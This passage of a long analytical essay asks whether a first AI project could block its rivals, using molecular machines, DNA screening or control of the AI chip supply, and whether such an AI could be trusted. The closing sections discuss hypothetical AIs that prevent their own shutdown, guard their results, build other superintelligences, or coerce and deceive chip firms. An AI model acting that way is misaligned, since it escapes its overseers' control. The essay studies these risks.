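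The companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), also covers removing atoms. The team used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 at 77 kelvin (about −196 °C) and the rest at 4 kelvin. The team used it to remove about ten atoms, one after another, to cut an L shape.

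These results support what Drexler told Smalley about reactions that go wrong, because the researchers made the reaction they wanted reliable by changing the surface or the tool. But the reactions so far involve only carbon pairs, silicon atoms and hydrogen atoms, on silicon surfaces in a very cold vacuum. Only the tool is diamond-like, and nothing in either preprint is made of diamond. Each molecule delivers one carbon pair, and then the operators have to find a fresh molecule. Both preprints also come from a company that wants to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare patents and treat the underlying data as the company's property, so confirmation by another laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

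This is still far from a factory because too many steps fail. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, the chance of a hundred placements in a row without a mistake is about 5 per cent. For an even chance of a million faultless placements, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million. A million carbon atoms make a cube of diamond less than 20 nanometres across, far smaller than a bacterium. The error rate could be higher if mistakes were corrected along the way. Blue and colleagues did this once, by removing a silicon atom that had come loose, though they call it only a preliminary form of error correction.

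### What AI can do with proteins

Yudkowsky's route starts with proteins, so it doesn't need cold vacuum chambers at first, and AI has transformed protein design. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how a protein folds, a question he hears less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts protein structures.

In July 2026, several dozen specialists in protein engineering surveyed their field and wrote that it seemed to be entering a golden age. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, write that AI has already transformed the design of new protein shapes and of enzymes that carry out reactions unknown in nature. The design of proteins that bind to a chosen target has also progressed quickly. With older methods, fewer than 1 per cent of designs generally worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01 per cent, according to *Design Trade-Offs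 between Target Binding and Self-Association*, which credits AI with improving these rates.

The success rate still depends on what the protein is for. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* reports that results remain inconsistent, and that designs meant to perform a function tend to fail more often than simple spiral-shaped ones. Ai and colleagues call it a "grand challenge" to engineer enzymes that reliably match natural ones. They often cannot explain why one design works and a closely related one fails. The training data is part of the problem. *De novo protein design* explains that the models learn mostly from still structures, although proteins often have to move to do their job. The main public database also contains mostly proteins that folded successfully, so the models have few failures to learn from.

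A first stage would need parts that move on command, and the best recent example is modest. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-legged protein, called Tumbleweed, that the researchers built to walk along DNA in 16-nanometre steps. Each foot binds to its own kind of site, and only while a particular chemical is present. The researchers wash three solutions over the walker in turn, changing them every seven seconds, and the order of the solutions sets the direction. The track had four sites in the test that showed the walker stepping.

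Building an artificial protein motor had been a goal of the field for years, so Tumbleweed is a real achievement, but it moves only when people change the liquid around it. The team assembled it largely from proteins whose behaviour they already knew, and had *E. coli* bacteria produce the pieces. A machine that copies itself would have to collect raw material, capture energy, make all its own parts and pass on the instructions for making them. In this experiment, Tumbleweed relied on the bacteria for all of this.

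### Whether intelligence is what is missing

Human researchers did all the work described so far, sometimes with the help of narrow AI models. In a comment on titotal's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that ordinary science probably would not produce nanofactories within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. His "wild guess" was about a 50 per cent chance that they could build some very powerful sort of nanofactory, and about 5 per cent for one made of diamondoid. He thought the first was more likely because an adequate material would be much easier to find than the best one.

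Titotal doubts that thinking is the bottleneck. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything but small systems, so researchers use approximations. Good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and researchers have to check the results with experiments. Samples take time to prepare, and equipment breaks. Moriarty's group gave up on diamond because a damaged probe tip was so hard to restore, a problem that none of the calculations about tools had predicted.

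Titotal argues that an AI relying on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace, and that to do without them it would first need people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people who only carry out an AI's instructions could work faster than ordinary researchers, and that superintelligences with an obedient nation behind them could have the laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal told other critics that the essay examined one proposed method and did not claim to refute AI risk as a whole.

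The history of protein design offers some support to both sides. As Ai and colleagues point out, researchers used machine learning to design proteins without first solving the physics of folding, which in the 1980s could reasonably have seemed necessary. A superintelligence might find similar ways round the problems of mechanosynthesis. But machine learning worked for proteins only because other scientists had spent decades measuring natural proteins and storing the results. The evidence so far on building in carbon and silicon atom by atom includes a few hundred recorded transfers at one company. An AI would probably have to collect much of the data itself by experiment.

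The other reply to titotal is that biology already makes replicating machines cheaply. A bacterium turns simple nutrients into a second bacterium without a factory. Titotal accepts the point, calls DNA-based nanotechnology the most promising part of the field, and gives a chance above 95 per cent that something self-replicating and more impressive than a bacterium is possible. Once one such machine exists, it could multiply quickly. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram and all its descendants copied themselves once a day, they would together weigh more than a tonne after sixty days, given enough material and energy.

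Living things prove that machines made of proteins can copy themselves in water, which is good evidence that replication itself is not the obstacle. They are much weaker evidence that proteins could start building in a different material, as the first stage requires, or that machines could work in the dry, hot interior of a server. Evolution also took billions of years and an enormous number of failures to produce the bacterium. Someone who starts from existing cells benefits from all that work only while the product stays close to what cells can already do.

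If Kokotajlo is right about the laboratory, the physical work *B* in premise 2 would take up to a couple of years before the first useful machine existed, and *B* has to fit inside the lead *L*. A laboratory that took even nine months to build would use up a lead as short as those of 2026, however fast the AI thought. The project could avoid this by building the laboratory before it had the AI, using existing laboratories, or starting with a lead of years. Kokotajlo's scenario also includes a nation that does what the AIs tell it, which most first projects would not have.

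Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. Titotal cites a 1999 page in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and reported that Drexler's rough estimate had been 2015. They were forecasting human research, so they could still be right about a superintelligence. But they had good theoretical grounds then too, and the practical problems turned out to be much worse than the theory suggested.

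### Finding every GPU

Even if the project overcomes all of this and has machines that can copy themselves outdoors, it still has to get them to the right chips. AI chips sit in data centres, universities, offices and homes, and some are still in unopened boxes. They are made from the same silicon as the processors in cars, hospital equipment and power stations, but differ in their layout and in what people use them for.

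A microscopic machine would have trouble seeing a chip's layout. For a machine a thousandth of a millimetre long, a chip 2.5 centimetres across is 25,000 body lengths wide. A person at the same scale would have to feel their way across a city 45 kilometres wide to work out what it was for. The machines could combine their findings, which would require them to communicate and compute together, or they could rely on a simpler sign, such as heat. But heat would miss GPUs stored in a warehouse and would also pick out many other electronics.

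There is a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million AI chips are scattered among 20 billion other processors, and that the machines classify 99.9 per cent of each kind correctly. They would miss 20,000 AI chips, which might be enough for someone to train a dangerous model, and would destroy 20 million processors that had nothing to do with AI. Lowering the threshold for destroying a processor would leave fewer AI chips but destroy more of the other processors, including those hospitals depend on. Even if the machines misclassified only a hundredth as many ordinary processors, they would still destroy 200,000 of them.

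The machines would have to reach the chips as well as recognise them. If a dangerous training run needs *m* chips and *N* exist, the machines have to destroy more than a fraction 1 − *m*/*N* of them, assuming that someone could collect the surviving chips and run them together. If the run needs 20,000 chips and the world has 20 million, that fraction is 99.9 per cent. Sealed stores and underground sites would be the hardest to enter, and a government that learned what was happening would move its chips there. Better algorithms would lower *m* over time, and factories would raise *N* again unless the machines stayed active for years.

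The project could make the task easier by targeting only large clusters. These are in buildings that have known addresses and use a lot of electricity, so the machines would not have to tell one chip from another. But a project that knows the addresses has less need of molecular machines, since it could attack the buildings in other ways or interfere with the supply of chips. Molecular machines would add most against small and hidden chips, which are the hardest to recognize. The hunt for chips is also one of Yudkowsky's reasons for not recommending the plan. A further problem is whether anyone could trust an AI with it.

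The molecular version of premise 3 looks weak for a project with a lead like those of 2026. The machines seem physically possible, and the Ottawa experiments have removed one of the older reasons for doubting this. But two of the four links have no working example. Developing them would take many experiments, and the final product would have to sort and reach chips more accurately than anyone has shown how to do. A project with a lead of many years would have better prospects, and the act that Yudkowsky prefers but has not named might require less.

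### Two ways to control synthetic biology

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. The first project could use it as a tool, as in the route from proteins to machines. Apart from that route, biology offers no obvious way to stop an AI project. Organisms do not target AI chips, and a disease would stop research only by harming people, perhaps on the scale that the block is supposed to prevent.

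The project, or a government, could also try to block others' access to synthetic biology. The usual proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses or investigates anything suspicious. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to do this, has long estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, which would leave about a fifth outside the agreement.

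Government rules were patchy at the end of 2025. Under a 2024 White House framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The framework did not cover privately funded buyers. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. In Britain, screening is voluntary under guidance published in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on suppliers, but the Act needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states before it takes effect.

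If screening were universal and never failed, a later AI, or a person using one, would find it much harder to get the material for an engineered pathogen. That would remove part of the risk *r* that each later project carries. If *r* is 5 per cent and half of it comes from biology, perfect screening cuts it to 2.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one of twenty projects causes a catastrophe falls from 64 to about 40 per cent. This large gain would not require a superintelligence. It is also an upper limit under these assumptions, because an AI trying to do harm could switch to another method.

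There would still be twenty projects, because training an AI takes chips, electricity, data and skilled people, but not synthetic DNA. Screening DNA orders would not necessarily stop a rival's AI from following Yudkowsky's route either. Suppliers check orders against lists of known pathogens and toxins, which would not include the parts of a molecular factory that nobody has designed yet.

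## Stopping rivals by controlling computer chips

A first project that cannot build molecular machines might still stop its rivals by controlling the supply of AI chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which people can count and guard, whereas algorithms are easy to copy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips with uranium, because states that secured uranium could limit who built a nuclear bomb. They aim to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. To block all its rivals, the first project would also have to keep chips away from large companies and great powers, which is much harder.

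### A short chain of firms

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, but a few other firms make them. A factory uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer (lithography), and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each and take 18 months to build. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. MacroPolo says Samsung is the only other firm that can make such chips in bulk.

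An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked to supply the processor with data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A packaging firm then joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Packaging is less concentrated than the other steps, and MacroPolo puts Chinese firms' share of the world market for packaging and testing at 25 per cent.

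How much a chip restriction disrupts other industries depends on which part of the supply chain a government targets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that the four AI chip designers it covers used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. But high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI. Closing TSMC's best production lines would therefore stop production of the world's phones as well as its AI chips, while restricting high-bandwidth memory would affect little besides AI.

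No AI company owns the chip supply chain, which runs through the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If the first superintelligence project were private, it could control chips only by buying them, persuading governments to act, or using its AI to coerce or deceive the firms in the chain.

### New chips and installed chips

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many simple operations per second. In April 2026, it noted that a correction of one million H100-equivalents to its ownership data was about 5 per cent of the total, so the world then had about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

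If the factories stopped, new chips would still reach customers for a while, because TSMC and its competitors finish a processor about 16 weeks before the product ships. After that, nobody could train a model too large for existing hardware unless better algorithms reduced the computation required. This would seriously hinder a rival that was counting on having two and a half times as many chips the next year. But every project would keep its existing chips, which would take years to wear out. At the speed assumed in the later example, training a model that needs 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year, so a stock of 50 million H100s could train more than 6,000 such models at once.

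A block therefore also has to cover almost all the installed chips, as with the molecular machines. If it missed one chip in every 50,000, enough would remain for a cluster of a thousand.

### The available means

A company could try to buy up the supply without a government's help. It would have to outbid some of the richest firms in the world every quarter, for an output that grows about 2.5-fold a year. The three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, so high prices already lead to more supply. Governments could also forbid suppliers from selling everything to one buyer. Nobody has tried to buy up the supply on this scale, and rivals would still have the chips they had already installed even if it worked.

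Export controls are the most mature way to keep chips from rivals. A government forbids firms to sell chips to certain countries or customers without a licence. The United States also applies its rules to many chips made in foreign factories, so its controls reach beyond American firms. Export controls have failed when smugglers got round them, when buyers rented chips abroad, when buyers made their own, and when the government changed its mind.

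A location check can show whether a chip is where its licence requires it to be. A trusted server sends the chip a question that can be answered only with a secret key stored inside the chip, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, which is nearly 4,000 kilometres from Singapore. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because they can delay the reply but not speed it up.

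Chipmakers could add such checks to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a well-defined technical problem, unlike enforcing export controls. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that some American lawmakers want to require location technology in advanced chips, but that people in the industry doubt it would end the smuggling. A smuggler might extract the key and use it to answer from somewhere else. A chip that is switched off cannot answer, and even a correct location does not reveal who is using the chip over the internet.

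Limits built into the chip would go further. The chip could stop working unless it received a signed permit every few weeks, or it could be blocked from connecting at high speed to more than a set number of other chips. A government would have to require these limits and designers would have to build them in, so they would mostly affect future chips. This is the least mature of the methods. Owners with good laboratories would try to defeat the limits, and chips that cannot connect at high speed could still exchange data over an ordinary network.

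Permits would also create a new danger, because whoever held the signing key could switch off every chip that needed a permit. If the first project's AI stole the key or took control of the office that issued permits, the project could carry out much of its block on rivals without building anything. But a hostile state or a rival's AI could do the same, which gives buyers a strong reason to refuse such chips.

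Data centres are already inspected on a small scale. Governments can inspect sites on their own territory, while foreign inspectors need permission. Sellers can demand access as a condition of sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a smuggling broker's $120 million order, which was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. It also covers allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

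Owners can also deceive inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that the defendants set up substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them to mislead auditors. Large sites are easy to find. Epoch AI tracks Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia partly through satellite images of its buildings and cooling equipment, and its *Huawei Horinger* lists the site at 170 megawatts of computing power. Smaller sites could be harder to find, since a thousand H100s need less than one per cent of that power and would fit inside an ordinary warehouse.

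### American controls on China

American policy towards China since 2022 is the closest thing to a real test of chip control. The policy is a weak version of such control, since the United States was trying to slow one country while letting most others buy chips.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains how BIS extended them a year later to less capable chips, more kinds of chipmaking equipment and more countries through which goods could reach China. In April 2025, the department required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July.

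President Trump then decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. From January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on Chinese shipments at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. By May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Not all of them reached the mainland. China has its own restrictions on H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments.

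Meanwhile, Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries, mostly in south-east Asia. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule restricting this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts the limit to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers that the exporter reports each month.

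ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of China's compute and a third (roughly 1.2 million H100s) of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each additional 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping 50 to 60 per cent of rented compute. Distillation and theft would probably shorten the delay in Chinese models' capabilities.

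It is uncertain whether the rule will stop that much. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose short videos, and according to ChinaTalk, a loose reading could turn this into a large loophole. The rule does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but the Commerce Department, which critics accuse of stalling, has to enforce it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A court might therefore find that BIS has exceeded its authority.

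The United States tightened its controls, loosened them twice and tightened them again within twenty months. Blocking rivals would require much steadier policy. The rule is also slow compared with the length of leads in 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and an American laboratory in first place would typically have lost it by then.

### Smuggling

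Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for exaggeration and undetected cases, assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely heavily on journalists' reports, and the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

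The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, or up to 1.5 million GPUs, has reached China. SemiAnalysis has not published a breakdown by chip type, so its figure is hard to compare with Epoch AI's.

Chip smuggling into China grew as the controls tightened, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so American authorities have to stop the chips before they arrive. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for 290 hidden clusters of a thousand H100s each.

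### What China made and trained anyway

The controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have worked better than those on chips. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories remain at the 5 to 7 nanometre generations, and they make little high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over that period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's compute output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Huawei plans to make up for its older processes by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030.

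The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* likewise concludes that even if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. Chipmaking machines are easier to control than chips because one company makes them, in small numbers, and knows who bought each one. But denying China the machines does not restrict chips made in other countries.

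Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind the American leaders despite having far less compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, more than double the seven-to-one ratio that Epoch AI's import figures imply. On either estimate, a severe chip shortage has delayed China by months rather than years.

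Chinese developers had more American chips than the rules were meant to allow, which weakens the case that compute matters less than supporters of controls believe. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, reports on an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. The weights of an open model carry traces of the hardware that trained it, and DePue found signs of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in leading models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The developers might have rented those chips legally abroad. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified.

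So nobody knows how far behind China would be under strict controls. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. That might have held China back much more. For premise 3, though, the leaks matter most. China obtained hundreds of thousands of chips despite the US government's efforts to prevent it, and a few thousand could be enough to defeat a block.

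### A hidden cluster

Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP and that a group has hidden 1,000 chips. Each chip delivers 4×10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed at the precision commonly used in training. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so the cluster delivers 1,000 × 4×10^14 × 3.15×10^7, or about 1.3×10^25 FLOP a year. At first, training the model would take almost eight years.

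Because algorithmic efficiency rises, a rival doesn't have to wait eight years. Once the compute required has fallen about eightfold, the run fits into a single year. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the eightfold drop takes 12 × ln 8 / ln *g* months.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a factor of about 3 a year for models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points to about 6. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how fast the least compute any model needed to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60. He calls it a quick analysis that might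 contain major mistakes.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months until the run fits into a year | Months until the earliest possible finish |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 23 | 35 |
| 6-fold | 14 | 24 |
| 16-fold | 9 | 18 |
| 60-fold | 6 | 13 |

The last column assumes that the group chooses the best moment to start. When algorithms improve quickly, the group does better to wait a little longer and do a shorter run. At the 60-fold rate, it would wait ten months and train for three.

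Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need. If it needed 10^28 FLOP, the group would have to wait about six years at the slowest rate, or twenty months at the fastest, before starting a one-year run. If the group had hidden 10,000 chips instead of 1,000, it could start a 10^26 FLOP run immediately and finish in under ten months.

These rates come from a period when thousands of researchers had plenty of chips. People find better algorithms largely by trying them out, and some improvements become apparent only in large models. A block that removed most research compute should therefore slow the progress that the hidden group is waiting for. If algorithms improved half as fast, with *g* falling to its square root, every figure in the middle column would double, to nearly four years at the slowest rate and one year at the fastest. Scher's rates might fall further than the others,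 because they measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level declines. Some developers who reach that level later could do so by distilling larger models, and a block would cut off the supply of new ones.

The slowdown might not be immediate, because the group could apply published techniques that nobody had yet combined and use existing AI models to search for more. It could also run experiments on its own chips, though this would leave less time for training. Even so, a block on research compute would delay the group for longer than the table suggests. How much longer depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on large experiments, which the estimates of *g* do not show.

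### Training at distant sites

The thousand chips do not have to be in one building. Normally, chips that train a model together exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each. Sending all of them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, which is far too long to do after every ten-second step. But if each site works alone for 500 steps, it trains for 83 minutes between exchanges, and a 27-minute exchange is tolerable.

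In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often than usual, and the models performed as well as with ordinary training. That does not show that the method works equally well for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP. China has opened a computing network across 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, claims that the network reaches 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but this figure has not been independently confirmed.

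If spreading out the chips wasted a fifth of their work, the group's wait would grow by only about two and a half months at the slowest rate in the table. Ten sites with a hundred chips each would be much harder to find than one with a thousand. The American rental rule is meant to prevent this kind of evasion by counting the combined capacity of linked data centres that share work, but this helps only if the authorities know the centres are linked.

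Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also see control of chips as an important way to stop dangerous AI development. They want many countries to build the ability to halt it together, and they think an American project to control AI worldwide would be unacceptably dangerous. They note that governments can see one another's AI projects today largely because advanced training needs many thousands of chips, and that this could change.

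### Models that nobody can recall

Chip controls restrict the training of new models, but they cannot recall a model whose weights have already been published. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. After publication, anyone may have a copy, and there is no list of who does. Destroying the original or closing the company that developed it would not remove those copies.

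A published model also gives a hidden group a head start. Suppose, again for illustration, that an open-weight model already had nine-tenths of the training that a dangerous one needed. The thousand chips could then do the remaining 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months, even without better algorithms. Developers cannot always build on an existing model this efficiently, but a group that starts from one may need less than the full 10^26 FLOP.

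The first project would therefore have to act before anyone published a dangerous model, and open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable open models if governments continue to regulate lightly. The November rule restricted rentals, but it also formally removed an earlier American control on exporting certain model weights. BIS had already said it would not enforce that control.

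If a dangerous model became public, controlling chips would still limit how many copies its users could run. That would help against an AI that is dangerous only in large numbers, such as one whose copies each do the work of a single skilled hacker. It would help much less if a few copies were enough to design a weapon.

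## Whether an AI strong enough to stop rivals can be trusted

An AI would have to know more science than any human team to design molecular machines. It would have to outwit or break into some of the best-defended organisations in the world to take over the chip supply against the wishes of the governments that control it. Premise 4 is that the first project can trust such an AI to stop the other projects without causing a catastrophe. A cautious project would rather use an AI too weak to do much harm, but Yudkowsky thinks no such AI could stop the others.

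### Why a weak AI might not do

In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal weak act" for what the cautious project wants to do, which is to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI by using one so weak that its operators need not care about its goals. He believes nobody has found such an act because none exists.

1. If people could stop the other projects with safe tools, they could do it now, without waiting for better AI.
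2. They can't, because the other projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would stop them.
3. An AI that changes this must therefore do things that people could not have worked out how to do.
4. Such an AI is not safe through weakness. It could cause a catastrophe, and only its design keeps it from doing so.

He compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its design keeps it stable.

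People can't stop the other projects today partly because they don't agree that they should. The governments along the chip supply chain could together halt most production without any new science, and a weak AI might help persuade them to do so. Yudkowsky dismisses this idea, giving the example of GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter while Facebook AI Research carries on. He is probably right that Twitter posts wouldn't be enough, though stronger evidence of danger might have more effect. But if a project persuades governments to act, the governments are the ones blocking its rivals, so this gap in his argument does little to support premise 4.

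The inference from "people can't do it now" to "people couldn't work out how" is also doubtful, because some tasks just take a long time. Suppose a worldwide system for inspecting chips would take 2,000 engineer-years to develop. Two hundred engineers would need ten years, which is far too long. An AI that made each of them ten times as productive would cut this to one year, even if it did nothing a good engineer couldn't do.

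This helps less against rivals who resist, since they would soon have similar AIs and could use them to evade the inspectors. AIs with ordinary abilities can also be dangerous in large numbers, so "weak" has to describe all the AIs the project runs taken together, not only each copy.

The last step leaves out AIs that are safe because they are narrow. AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures better than any person can, and nobody fears that it will seize control. Yudkowsky replies that the best methods for solving hard problems also solve problems people would rather the AI left alone. For example, a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because driving is the same skill in both.

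The commercial models of 2026 fit his description better than AlphaFold does. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for complex professional work, such as building financial models and preparing spreadsheets. The same model is good at attacking browsers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have trained it for security work as well, so the result doesn't prove that the skill arose without such training.

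Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a project that plans to stop rivals by force. The rivals will hide chips, change suppliers and study the project's tools for weaknesses, and a narrow tool can't respond to those moves. The argument is weaker as a general rule, because cheaper inspections could make a large difference to governments that already wanted them.

### An AI for one task

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the first project must teach its AI everything people value. The hope is that a limited AI, confined to one task, would avoid most of the problem. Its developers wouldn't have to specify what a good future looks like. They could keep it ignorant of whatever the task doesn't require, such as how people think, which would make it worse at manipulating them. Once it finished the task, it would have no further use for power.

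That last advantage exists only if the AI treats the task as finished. Suppose an AI has completed its task and estimates a 99.9 per cent chance that the result will last. If its goal is to make that chance as high as possible, it can still raise it slightly by guarding the result, and slightly more by making sure that nobody switches it off. A goal of "at least 99 per cent, then stop" would in theory remove this incentive. But developers train an AI until its behaviour satisfies them, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that training produces exactly the goal they intended.

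Yudkowsky's favourite illustration involves strawberries. In *Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the task is to get an AI to understand the request "give me a strawberry" and not bring a plastic one. He sets aside side effects, such as the AI mugging somebody for a strawberry. In the better-known version, from MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the task is to "make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level".

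He chose it because it is technically hard but clearly physically possible, and it raises no moral dilemma. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology. He still thought that getting the two strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe was 90 per cent of the work of alignment, perhaps 99. The AI might find it useful to build other superintelligences to help, to prevent its own shutdown, or to put fortresses round the plate.

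He saw a deeper difficulty in how developers make AIs. Natural selection shaped humans only to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to spread their genes. He expects the same mismatch in an AI that becomes generally intelligent because its developers trained it very hard on a task. Christiano considers this analogy weak because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient, at least within the range of present human behaviour.

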